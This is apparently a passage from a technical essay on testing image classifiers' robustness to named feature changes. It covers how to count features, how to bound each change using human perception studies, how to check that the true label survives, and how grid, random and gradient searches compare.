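On average, 16.3% of the study's tests exposed a failure. The average over everything the researchers tried would be lower, because they had excluded combinations of feature and requirement that produced no failures in the broad first round, such as background changes for four of the driving requirements. Automated checks judged that 93.4% of the edited pictures still met the requirement's condition (91.3% for driving, 95.5% for the campus rover and 99.7% for Mars). The figure fell to 71.4% for edits to tree density under one driving requirement, but the researchers inspected some of those pictures and thought the check was too strict.

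### Perturbing the layers of a generator

An older method changes unnamed properties without written instructions. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that uses BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture through a sequence of layers. Early layers influence large-scale properties such as the shape of a building, and late layers influence details such as the texture of a brick. Dunn and colleagues added small numbers to the values inside chosen layers, and the remaining layers produced the picture from the changed values.

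The researchers chose those numbers by following the gradient of the classifier under attack towards a wrong label picked at random. They began with a tight limit on the total size of the change and loosened it slightly after each step until the classifier gave the wrong label. A typical attack took about 100 steps and a minute on one graphics processor. Five people then voted on whether the original image showed what it was supposed to and whether the altered image still did.

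The average size of the change needed varied greatly between classifiers. Larger numbers mean a more robust classifier, and they are comparable only within a column:

| Classifier | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six layers | Last six layers (fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary training | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, ordinary training with extra data | 97 | 22 | 24 |
| ResNet50, trained against L2 pixel noise | 33 | 21 | 141 |
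| ResNet50, trained against L∞ pixel noise | 29 | 22 | 102 |

Training against pixel noise made the ResNet50 much more robust to fine changes and much less robust to coarse ones. These classifiers would rank in nearly the opposite order if the feature set contained only textures and noise rather than only shapes and backgrounds.

But the method does not produce a count of features. Dunn and colleagues made a classifier label a volcano "goldfish" with an attack that darkened the sky, added an eruption of lava and a rocky outcrop, flattened the volcano's slope and altered the texture of the trees. A person could list five or more changes, but the attacker made them all through one set of adjustments. Treating "coarse", "medium" and "fine" as three features would not give a useful count either, because a change of unlimited size to one group of layers would be enough to change the label of most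 pictures.

SeFaR's features have names, so a tester can at least count how many of them an attack used. Its search is weaker than that of Dunn and colleagues, who steer each change towards an error. SeFaR makes ten edits without using the network, so ten harmless edits are poor evidence that a feature is safe. However, this lets testers compare networks on the same edited pictures, whereas pictures from Dunn and colleagues' method are tailored to the classifier they attacked. Both methods miss any variation in real pictures that their generative model hasn't learned.

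### When two features are really one

The main difficulty in listing features is deciding what makes two of them distinct. Suppose the tester in the running example decides that brightness and contrast are both aspects of "illumination" and merges them into one feature. The attacker can still set each one anywhere within its old range, but changing both now counts as one change instead of two.

Thirty images had a feature robustness of two when brightness and contrast were separate features. If changing both flips the label of 12 of them, counting the two as one feature lowers the feature robustness of those 12 to one. Another 15 images had a feature robustness of three. If the attack on 5 of them used both brightness and contrast, those 5 now need only two changes.

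| Most features the attacker may change | Correct with five features | Correct with brightness and contrast merged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 1 | 75 | 63 |
| 2 | 45 | 40 |

R(1) has fallen by 12 percentage points, even though the classifier and the set of pictures the attacker can make are unchanged. The median is still two, so reporting only the median would hide this drop.

Merging features never raises an image's count as long as the attacker keeps all the old options. Merging two features lowers the count by at most one, because an attack that uses "illumination" can be described with the old list by adding at most one name. Merging all five features into "appearance" lowers R(1) to 22% and gives every image that the attacker can flip a count of one.

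Splitting a feature into several can raise the number of changes counted, as with the horizontal and vertical shifts in Engstrom and colleagues' attack. If brightness in the red, green and blue channels is treated as three features, brightening the whole picture counts as three changes.

SeFaR's driving results show the same effect outside an invented example. Changing "background" as a single feature broke the rule about the leftmost lane in 90.3% of tests, while changing lighting alone broke it in 29.1%. A tester who lists "background" as one feature would report that one change is nearly always enough, but might report that many pictures need two or more if its parts were listed separately.

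There are several reasonable grounds for calling features distinct, and they lead to different conclusions about brightness and contrast. Editing software has a separate control for each, and a person can tell a dark photograph from a washed-out one, which are reasons to count them as two features. But a ready-made phone filter may change both at once, and a classifier that resists changes to one may tend to resist changes to the other, which are reasons to count them as one.

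### Testing for overlap

Researchers have tried to measure that last kind of similarity. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, propose a score based on whether training against one change also protects against another. They train three copies of a network: s on unaltered pictures, m₁ with change 1 added to half of its training pictures, and m₂ with change 2 added in the same way. For each network they compute R₁, its accuracy under change 1 divided by its accuracy on unaltered pictures, and R₂, the same ratio for change 2. The overlap score is

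O = max { 0, ½ × [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(s)) ÷ (R₂(m₂) − R₂(s)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(s)) ÷ (R₁(m₁) − R₁(s)) ] }

Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other change divided by the benefit of training on the change itself. Suppose the ratio for brightness is 0.6 after ordinary training, 0.9 after training on brightness and 0.75 after training on contrast. Training on contrast then gives half the benefit of training on brightness. If the ratio for contrast is 0.5 after ordinary training, 0.9 after training on contrast and 0.6 after training on brightness, training on brightness gives a quarter of the benefit of training on contrast. The overlap score is the average of the two fractions, 0.375. The score is 1 for identical changes and 0 when training on either change doesn't help with the other.

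The researchers suggest adding a change to a benchmark only if it overlaps with none of the changes already there. By this rule, occlusion qualifies for ImageNet-C, because neither a flat-coloured square placed at random on the picture nor a flat-coloured border overlapped with any of the benchmark's 15 changes. Three of the four networks that other researchers had built to do well on ImageNet-C handled both worse than an ordinary network did. But applying the rule takes a lot of computing. Measuring the overlap among the 15 changes on two network designs took 30 trained networks and two weeks on one graphics processor.

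Laugros and colleagues used the same score in their other 2021 study to group 40 image changes into six categories. Changes to brightness and contrast fell into one category, which supports merging them. To check the categories, they measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost under each change. Losses under two changes from the same category had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.10 for changes from different categories.

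That is good evidence that the categories reflect something real about classifiers, but the number six depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose. They added categories until the average similarity within them passed 0.5, and a stricter threshold would have given more. One of the six was also a mixture that they expected to split if they added more changes. A tester still has to decide how much brightness and contrast can overlap before they count as one feature.

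Mintun and colleagues offer a measure that takes less computation. They run a trained network on about 100 pictures before and after a change and record the average shift in the network's internal description of them. Two changes count as similar if they produce similar shifts. The measure detects resemblances that aren't obvious from the changes' names, such as the one between motion blur and overlaying several shifted copies of a picture. However, it predicted errors poorly for brightness, possibly because brightness already varies so much between pictures, so it is a doubtful guide to whether brightness and contrast belong together.

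Judging by eye takes even less effort, but can mislead. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a network on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. People see little difference between this and uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, but the network did no better than guessing among 16 categories on pictures with uniform noise.

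Laugros and colleagues found that the three kinds of noise in ImageNet-C overlap heavily, which seems to contradict this. But Geirhos and colleagues trained their network only on noisy pictures, while half of Laugros and colleagues' training pictures were unaltered. The uniform-noise pictures were also grey and low in contrast. Overlap may therefore depend on the training as well as on the two changes.

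The overlap score measures whether protection carries over between features on average, so even a perfect score would not give the count for a particular image. An attacker may still need to change both of two heavily overlapping features to flip a given label. Overlap does affect how to interpret the count. A count of two may reflect one underlying weakness if the features are brightness and contrast, but more likely reflects two if they are rotation and occlusion.

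### Whether one attack can stand in for another

If some features overlap, a tester could try to shorten the list by keeping one from each group. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, tried this with attacks that change individual pixels rather than named features. They ran 12 attacks in 222 configurations on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures against two classifiers, producing 22,200 altered pictures per classifier. For each altered picture, they computed 12 measures of its distance from the original, including the four pixel norms and several measures of image quality.

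To group attacks together, the researchers required them to change images in similar ways, succeed at similar rates, and be about equally easy for two defensive programs to detect. Only one pair, whose attacks search for adversarial images by much the same method, met all three criteria on both classifiers. Another pair, in which one attack is a repeated version of the other, met them on one classifier and partly on the second. The researchers found no other dependable groups and concluded that dropping any attacks from a test puts the test's validity at risk.

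These results come from only a hundred small pictures and two classifiers, and the researchers call them preliminary. The categories of Laugros and colleagues were more successful, perhaps because they grouped changes by their effect on trained networks rather than by how they altered the picture. But changes in the same category evidently still differ in ways that matter, so these categories don't justify keeping only one change from each either. With all six categories covered, the average correlation with natural losses was 0.716 for one change per category, 0.740 for two and 0.748 for three.

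It is safer to test every feature first and decide afterwards whether to merge any that overlap. That way, overlap can affect how the features are counted without removing any of the attacker's options.

### What a tester must publish

For each feature, the tester should publish its name, its range, the code that changes it, and the settings an attacker can adjust. For a feature called "illumination", for example, the tester should state whether one control changes brightness and contrast together or the attacker can set them separately. For features that depend on a generative model, the tester should also publish the model's version, the instructions given to it, and all the edited images. Dunn and colleagues and Mozumder and colleagues both released their data.

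The tester should also report where the list came from, when they fixed it, which features they rejected, and which of the listed features the classifier trained on. The date matters most for lists based on users' behaviour. If the tester added features after seeing failures, as SeFaR is designed to do, a comparison with another classifier is fair only if both are tested on the same final list.

The results for every set of features on every image are the most important. Five features give 31 sets that change something, so the 95 correctly labelled images in the running example need 2,945 entries, each recording either a successful attack or that the search found none. A search that stops at the first success is not enough, because it might find that brightness and rotation change an image's label but miss that brightness and contrast do too. With the full table, a reader who thinks that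 brightness and contrast are one feature can merge them and recalculate the curve without running the classifier again, but splitting a feature requires new attacks.

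## Limiting each change and checking that the true label survives

A count of changed features is meaningful only if the tester limits how far each feature may change. Suppose the attacker in the running example may cover the entire picture. The attacker can then turn every image into the same blank square, which the classifier must give some label, such as "cat". This one change flips the label of every image that wasn't already labeled "cat". Turning the brightness all the way down has the same effect. With ten equally common classes, R(1) can therefore be at most 10%, however good the classifier is.

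If a change turns a picture of a dog into a blank square, a flipped label is not really a mistake, because a person couldn't find the dog either. The range allowed for each change should therefore be content-preserving, meaning that a person would still give the changed image its original label. But a range can also be too narrow. If the attacker may rotate a picture by at most a tenth of a degree, almost any classifier will look robust to rotation.

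### Convention and physical limits

The easiest way to set a range is to reuse one from earlier work, which also makes results comparable. ImageNet-C, for example, fixes five amounts for each of its simulated changes. But the same setting affects different pictures differently. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that brightening a dark picture can make an object easier to see, while brightening a pale one can hide it.

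A tester who knows where the classifier will run can instead use the physical limits of that setting, such as how far a camera mount can tilt. Hu and colleagues used CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards for computer vision, to choose safety-relevant changes. They kept 954 of its 1,470 entries and compared them with 50 image changes from two software collections. Forty-five of the changes matched a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. They then tested eight, each matching a different entry.

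To decide how large each change could be, Hu and colleagues measured how much change people could tolerate. The checklist had helped them choose the changes but not the amounts. Physical limits alone aren't enough to set the amounts, because real fog can hide a car completely.

### How much change people tolerate

The researchers made 1,000 altered pictures for each of the eight changes and recruited about 2,000 people online to judge them. Five people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and said whether it showed a car.

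To compare different changes, they used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of a picture's visual information survives. An undamaged picture scores 1. They defined visual change as

Δv = 1 − VIF,

and set it to zero if the change was invisible or improved the picture. They then looked for the Δv at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on unaltered pictures. A dash means that they did not test the change on that collection.

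| Change | Limit on ImageNet photographs | Limit on CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | – |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | – |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | – |

The paper's worked example for brightness uses 0.8 rather than 0.87. People tolerated less change in the tiny CIFAR-10 images, so a tester can't reuse one dataset's limits for another.

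The limits may also be too generous for harder tasks. A blur that leaves a car recognisable as a car could hide the difference between two breeds of dog. The limits reflect average accuracy, and some pictures become unrecognisable well before the average falls. But people who had longer than a fifth of a second to look could probably still recognise pictures with larger changes.

A larger study by some of the same researchers, *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), used 14 changes, 16 classes and 7,718 people. It found that people's accuracy declined slowly as visual change increased, then much faster after a turning point. That point is a natural place to end a change's range. It was similar among five kinds of blur and among four kinds of noise, so one experiment could set the limit for each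 group.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much of the scale from no change to total distortion ImageNet-C covers. It covers 59% of the scale for brightness but only 33% for motion blur. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no pictures with a visual change below 0.5. Because of this gap, one network beat another on ImageNet-C's noisy pictures but lost to it across the full scale.

Neither study included occlusion. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) placed horizontal stripes over 80 ImageNet photographs. Participants saw a striped picture for 150 milliseconds, then an uncovered one, and said whether both showed the same kind of object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 165 people whose data the researchers kept were right 93.0% of the time without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with stripes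 in a colour from the object, and 85.5% with stripes in a colour from the background.

The stripes covered the same area each time, so limiting area alone doesn't fully determine how hard a picture is to recognise. The difference between black and background colours was small for people, but older convolutional networks showed a strong opposite trend, doing worst with black. A tester should therefore fix the colour of the covering or list it as something the attacker controls.

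In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of strong artificial distortions, vision models were typically more accurate than people on pictures with occlusion or altered lighting. Limiting changes to what people can still recognize excludes pictures with no agreed label, but it may also exclude some that would help distinguish between the best classifiers.

For rotation, shift and scaling, researchers have measured when people notice a change rather than when they stop recognising the object. In *Assessing invariance to affine transformations in image quality metrics* (2024), people began to notice a rotation of natural pictures at about 3.6 degrees and an enlargement at about 3%. These thresholds suit tests in which the attacker must go unnoticed, but they are much too strict for changes that only need to preserve the content, since a dog rotated by 3.6 degrees is still a dog. Engstrom and colleagues'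 limit of 30 degrees is more than eight times the rotation threshold.

### Putting unlike features on one scale

A tester who wants to be equally strict about every feature needs a common scale. Δv works for brightness, blur and noise, but Shen and colleagues say it does not apply to geometric changes such as rotation.

In *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017) propose a measure for geometric changes and explain why two simpler ones fail. The settings can't be compared directly because rotation is measured in degrees and shift in pixels. The L2 distance between the original and final pictures also fails, partly because it can stop growing as the change gets larger. Suppose a black picture contains one white pixel with a value of 1. Moving that pixel one place changes two values by 1, so the L2 distance is √2, or about 1.41. Moving it five places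 also changes two values by 1, so the distance is the same.

Their measure, called a geodesic distance, follows the picture along the way:

1. Divide the transformation into small steps.
2. Find the L2 distance between each picture and the next.
3. Add these distances.
4. Divide the total by the L2 norm of the original picture, √Σxᵢ², so that bright and dark pictures are comparable.

If x₀ is the original, x_N is the final picture and the others are the steps between them, the distance is

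d = (‖x₁ − x₀‖ + ‖x₂ − x₁‖ + … + ‖x_N − x_{N−1}‖) ÷ ‖x₀‖.

The white pixel's score is now 1.41 for a shift of one place and 7.07 for a shift of five. Strictly, a geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path through the set of transformed pictures. Finding that path is very slow when several transformations are combined, so Kanbak and colleagues assume that the direct path is the shortest.

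A classifier's score on an image is the smallest distance at which the classifier's label for that image changes. In a test on 1,000 handwritten digits, a slow but thorough search gave a small network an average score of 1.54 when the attacker could only shift the digits and 1.25 when it could also rotate and scale them. Combining changes therefore reduced the total distance the attacker needed, although these averages don't show how many kinds of change each attack used.

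To set ranges with this measure, the tester can choose one maximum distance and allow each image the largest rotation, shift and scaling within it. The ranges then vary by image, so a photograph of a plain wall can be rotated much further than one of a striped shirt. How easily people notice a change also depends on the image. Daudén-Oliver, Agost-Beltran and colleagues (2024), in *RAID-Database*, found that the same rotation is more visible in a picture with a clear horizon.

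But two changes of equal distance may not be equally visible. Kanbak and colleagues used the measure only for geometric changes, and extending it to brightness gives odd results. Brightening a uniformly grey picture from 0.5 to 0.7 scores 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, less than a third of the score for moving the white pixel one place, though most people would probably say the grey picture had changed more.

Daudén-Oliver and colleagues built a scale from human judgements instead. They showed 105 observers two pairs of pictures at a time and asked which pair differed more. From over 20,000 answers, they estimated a curve for how quickly the visible difference grows with each type of change: rotation, shift, scaling and noise. They then divided each curve by the inconsistency in the observers' answers. For one photograph, a rotation of 4 degrees scored 1.04 and a rotation of 18 degrees scored 4.92. But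 no observer compared a rotation directly with noise, so scores for different types of change are comparable only if that inconsistency can be treated as the same unit for all of them.

The human data also give some support to adding up small steps. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) measured the distance networks assign between each slightly shifted picture and the next, rather than between each shifted picture and the original, and got curves that closely resemble the human ones.

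*Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) shows how a tester could turn such thresholds into matched ranges. Its level for a just noticeable change covers rotations of 2.3 to 3.2 degrees, enlargements of 2% to 3%, and shifts of 5% to 7% of the image's size. However, it grades brightness, contrast, saturation and hue separately, using a standard measure of colour difference.

No practical measure of distance between pictures can guarantee that the true label stays the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned with human labels if every picture with the same label as the original is closer to it than any picture with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had one could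 label a new picture correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. A tester therefore has to check the changed pictures as well as limit the size of each change.

### Ranges that are safe separately but not together

Hu et al. and Shen et al. applied one named change to each picture, so their limits don't show what happens when an attacker combines several changes, each within its own range.

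Suppose the attacker may raise brightness by adding 0.2 to every pixel value and raise contrast by a factor of 1.3. Published composite attacks use ranges of about this size. Some software raises contrast by multiplying the pixel values, and some by multiplying their distance from mid-grey (0.5), as in the earlier example. Either way, any value that reaches 1 becomes pure white. The table shows the lowest original value at which this happens.

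| Change | Contrast multiplies the value | Contrast multiplies the distance from mid-grey |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness alone | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| Contrast alone | 0.769 | 0.885 |
| Brightness, then contrast | 0.569 | 0.685 |
| Contrast, then brightness | 0.615 | 0.731 |

In the first version, raising brightness and then contrast turns a pixel of value p white if 1.3 × (p + 0.2) ≥ 1, or p ≥ 0.569. Raising contrast first turns it white if 1.3p + 0.2 ≥ 1, or p ≥ 0.615.

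Suppose a photograph shows a pale bird with a value of 0.65 against a sky with a value of 0.75. Brightness alone raises these values to 0.85 and 0.95, and contrast alone (in the first version) raises them to 0.845 and 0.975. The bird is still visible in both cases. Applying both changes, in either order, turns the bird and the sky pure white, so the bird disappears. If the classifier then changes its label, a tester who had only checked each change's range separately would wrongly record a feature robustness of at most two.

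Each combination therefore needs its own label check. The definition of a set that works should also require that people still give the altered picture its original label. Checking the successful attacks themselves is safer than checking a random sample of pictures from each combination, because an attacker doesn't choose at random and may find the few settings that destroy the object.

If an attack fails the label check, the tester should discard that picture and keep searching the same set of features. For example, two changes at their maximum may hide a bird completely, but a weaker combination could leave it visible and still fool the classifier. Ruling out the set after one failed check would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

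### Label checks by people

The running example has at most 2,945 successful attacks to check, one for each combination of image and feature set. If five people judge each altered picture, that makes at most 14,725 judgements, not counting repeats after failed checks. Hu and colleagues collected 80,000 judgements, so checking every successful attack is realistic for a test of this size.

Without such checks, many labels can be wrong. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) used generative models to make images that classifiers got wrong, then had 364 people assess them. When one diffusion model made small changes, 93% of the valid images that started as pizzas still showed pizza, but only 49% of those that started as teddy bears still showed teddy bears. An average over all classes would have hidden this difference.

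People also disagree. That study and *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) both used two assessors per picture and dropped the pictures on which they differed. In the 2022 study, the assessors agreed on only 68% to 76% of the altered house-number pictures, depending on the tool that made them. The dropped pictures are probably the most ambiguous ones, so leaving them out can make labels seem to survive more often than they do. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) reports such checks in a better format, giving the share of pictures that kept their label, the share that people marked as unsure, and a measure of agreement between assessors.

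Keeping an attack within a standard pixel-norm limit does not guarantee that the true label survives. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept the correct label on 73.71% of 10,000 pictures under L∞ noise of up to 8/255, a record at the time. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 then tried to label the 2,629 altered pictures that the network got wrong. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence, and judged the other 727 invalid.

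Removing those 727 raised the network's score to 79.49%. This is a reasonable correction to the benchmark, but it does not show how the network would score if the attacker had to preserve the label, because some of the 727 originals may have had other, valid attacks within the same limit. There were also few assessors, and they belonged to the team whose network they were checking.

### Label checks by models

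Automatic checks take less work than human ones, but they can measure how unusual an image is instead of whether its label still holds. The 2022 study tested two programs that learn what a dataset normally looks like and reject images that differ too much from it. DeepXplore, one of the tools it assessed, changes the lighting of a picture or covers parts of it. People accepted 81% of DeepXplore's altered handwritten digits as valid digits, but each program accepted only 35%, probably because the originals all have plain black backgrounds and many of the altered ones do not.

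The programs also made the opposite mistake. They accepted every house-number picture from another tool, Sinvad, but only 9% of the pictures that people considered valid still showed the original digit.

*VLTest* (2026) asks a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, the more relevant question of whether the known answer is preserved, changed or no longer meaningful after the input is altered. The model is given the original input, its answer and the altered version, and may abstain. It does not see the output of the system under test, so that output cannot influence its verdict. It also doesn't have to label the altered picture from scratch, a task on which GPT-4 scored only 44% in the CIFAR-10 study, compared with roughly 64% for the average person.

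However, a model's reliability varies with the question. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of image generators, compared a vision-language model with human annotators. In experiments with a single annotator, agreement ranged from 81% to 99.7% on questions about colour and negation, but was 72% on counting objects and 63% on whether a reflection had disappeared. These results suggest that a tester should measure agreement with people separately for each feature, although the experiments did not check labels. SeFaR also supports this, since its researchers thought its automated check was too strict about tree density.

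A model may also share weaknesses with the classifier. If the same attack fools both, the model will classify the true label as changed, and the tester will discard a genuine attack. People should therefore check a sample of the pictures that the model rejects as well as those it accepts.

### Classifiers that ignore real changes

A classifier that answers "dog" to every picture never changes its label, so every picture of a dog has infinite feature robustness. Measuring ordinary accuracy reveals this flaw, because the classifier mislabels pictures of anything else. A classifier with a subtler flaw, which researchers call excessive invariance, could label unaltered pictures correctly but keep its answer when somebody alters a picture so much that it shows a different object.

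Training for robustness can make a network keep its label when the true label has changed. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that networks trained to resist pixel noise were more vulnerable to this error than ordinary ones. Tramèr and colleagues explain this by misaligned distances. Suppose a picture of a 3 is closer, in a pixel norm, to some picture of a 5 than to another picture of the same 3. If the network is trained to keep its label only for changes smaller than the distance to the 5, it may still get the more distant 3 wrong. If it is trained to keep its label far enough out to include that 3, it will also call the 5 a 3, so no single limit prevents both errors.

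To test this, they altered handwritten digits so that the true label would change while the changes to the pixels stayed within a given limit. Their program took a digit, searched for the closest example of a different digit after small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

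| Alteration | Share of digits with a new label |
|---|---|
| Few pixels changed (L0), by program | 55% |
| L∞ up to 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞ up to 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ up to 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞ up to 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The robust networks were worse at following these changes. On the successful L0 alterations, an ordinary network agreed with people's new label 80% of the time, and one trained against L2 noise 27%. On the program's successful alterations with L∞ up to 0.4, the ordinary network agreed 51% of the time, and one trained against L∞ noise 16%. The samples are small, but every robust network did worse than the ordinary one on all three kinds of automated alteration.

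One network came with a proof that it would return the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ change up to 0.4. At that limit, it returned the original label on 96% of the program's 100 digits but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade digits, it agreed with people on only 12%. The proof was correct, but the limit was wide enough to include pictures whose true label had changed.

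Such networks can still do well on ordinary tests because the data are so tidy. Tramèr and colleagues note that the number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in this dataset, even under heavy noise, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. When they added small rotations and shifts to the training, the networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large amounts of noise still did worse than an ordinary network.

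Later work has partly reduced the trade-off. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested networks on 100 digits altered by hand so that their true labels changed. An ordinary network labelled 80.0% of them correctly, and training against pixel noise reduced this to 57.9%. Training on both noise and altered digits gave 71.0%, but accuracy under noise was 79.0%, down from 88.9% with noise training alone.

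Rauter and colleagues also show that retraining on wrong labels can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. The program's labels for its altered digits were unreliable, so they had ten people relabel 500 of the digits. Retraining the ordinary network on the program's labels reduced its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, while retraining it on the human labels reduced it only to 95.0%.

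There is some evidence of the problem beyond digits. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) found that common vision models could stay confident in a picture's original label while it was changed continuously into one that people would see as entirely different. Networks trained to resist pixel noise were insensitive to changes far beyond the limit used in their training. The CIFAR-10 study found a related problem in how testers score attacks. For 39% of its 727 invalid pictures, the network and most of the people chose the same new label, so the benchmark had wrongly counted the network's answer as an error.

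Most of this evidence concerns pixel noise, but changes to named features can cause the same error. A handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a network trained to ignore every rotation can't distinguish the two. Covering part of an 8 can turn it into a 3. A tester can put such pictures in a separate test, have people label them, and report how often the classifier gives the new label. If a classifier keeps its label under content-preserving changes but also labels the upside-down 6 as a 6, its count is high partly because it ignores rotation even when rotation changes the true label.

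## Searching for the smallest set of changes

A tester can find the feature robustness of an image by trying every feature on its own, then every pair, then every set of three, and so on. The search stops at the first change that flips the classifier's label and passes the label check. The feature robustness is the number of features in that change. This works for any classifier, because the tester only has to run it and read the label.

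### The cost of trying everything

Suppose the tester tries ten amounts of each of the five features in the running example, not counting "no change". Each pair of features then has 10 × 10 = 100 combinations, and there are ten pairs, so testing all the pairs takes 1,000 runs of the classifier. If the order of the changes matters, testing takes twice as many runs for pairs and six times as many for sets of three.

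| Features changed | Number of sets | Settings per image, one fixed order | Settings per image, every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 50,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 100,000 | 12,000,000 |

With a fixed order, finding the count for all 95 correctly labelled images takes at most about 4.4 million runs. The 22 images whose label never changes account for 80% of that, because the tester has to try all 161,050 settings on each. Trying every order raises the total to about 327 million. At 10,000 small images a second, the fixed order takes about seven minutes and trying every order takes about nine hours.

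A table of results for every set takes more runs, because the search can't stop at the first set that changes an image's label. With a fixed order, it takes at most 15.3 million runs. Many entries don't need a run, though, because any set that contains a smaller successful set also changes the label.

Ten amounts may also be too few, since the label can change between two grid points. Using twenty amounts raises the number of settings for the five-feature set from 100,000 to 3.2 million, even with a fixed order. For larger sets, researchers therefore use searches that try only some of the settings.

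### Why a weak search makes a classifier look robust

Any set of changes that a search finds does change the label, but the search may miss a smaller set that also works. Its count can therefore be too high, but never too low.

In the running example, 30 images have a feature robustness of two. Suppose a careless search misses the right pair of features for ten of them and changes the label only with three. R(2) then appears to be 55% instead of 45%, and the median appears to rise from two to three, even though the classifier is the same.

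The weakest search is a single random draw. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes perturbations that change hue, saturation, contrast and brightness by random amounts within fixed ranges. Random draws reasonably measure how well a classifier handles ordinary variation, but an attacker can try many settings and keep the worst. In tests by Engstrom and colleagues, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 60.9% of pictures correctly after a random rotation and shift, compared with 2.8% when the attacker searched a grid of rotations and shifts.

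### Grid search and gradient search

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of searching for a rotation and shift that would make a classifier fail. Grid search tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts. "Worst of 10" tried ten random settings and kept the most damaging one. Gradient search started from a random setting and took 200 gradient steps towards higher error.

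Gradient search did badly here, although it is the standard method for pixel noise and reliably finds strong attacks there. The table shows the percentage of pictures that each network still labelled correctly.

| Network | Unaltered | Gradient search | Worst of 10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training | 99.3 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| Digits, trained against L∞ noise | 98.7 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
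| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L∞ noise | 80.2 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

Ten random guesses worked better than 200 steps of gradient search on every network in the table. Gradient search also ranked networks in the wrong order. It made the ordinary CIFAR-10 network look nearly twice as robust as the one trained against noise, but grid search shows that the ordinary network is less robust. On digits, the noise-trained network comes out slightly ahead under gradient search but far behind under grid search.

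A gradient search can get stuck because the error rises and falls as the angle changes. Suppose the error rises as a picture turns from zero to four degrees, falls until ten, then climbs until the label changes at seventeen. A gradient search that starts at six degrees moves back to four and stays there, because every small step away from four lowers the error. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the error for a few random pictures and found many such low peaks. Handwritten digits had fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives little guidance. They also found that the angles at which a network mislabels a picture often form several separate groups.

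Random guessing works well when many settings fool the classifier. If 20% of settings do, ten guesses all fail only 11% of the time. If 1% do, ten guesses all fail 90% of the time, and the tester needs 459 guesses to bring the chance of failure below 1%. Engstrom and colleagues found that only a small number of settings fooled the network on most images, but at least 20% of settings did on a significant fraction of images.

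A grid search avoids the problem of low peaks, but the number of combinations grows too quickly for long feature lists. Five features with 31 amounts each give 28.6 million combinations, not counting the different orders in which the changes can be applied.

### Random and evolutionary search

Volpi and Murino (2019), in *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets*, searched a set of sequences of changes too large to test in full. They used ten transformations, mostly of colour and light, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness and the strength of the red channel. Most could be applied in 20 or 30 different amounts, for a total of 211 choices at each step. This gives about 9.4 million sequences of three steps and about 418 billion of five.

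Their random search drew sequences at random, measured the classifier's accuracy under each one, and kept the sequence with the lowest accuracy. Their evolutionary search used earlier results to choose what to try next:

1. Draw ten random sequences and measure the classifier's accuracy under each.
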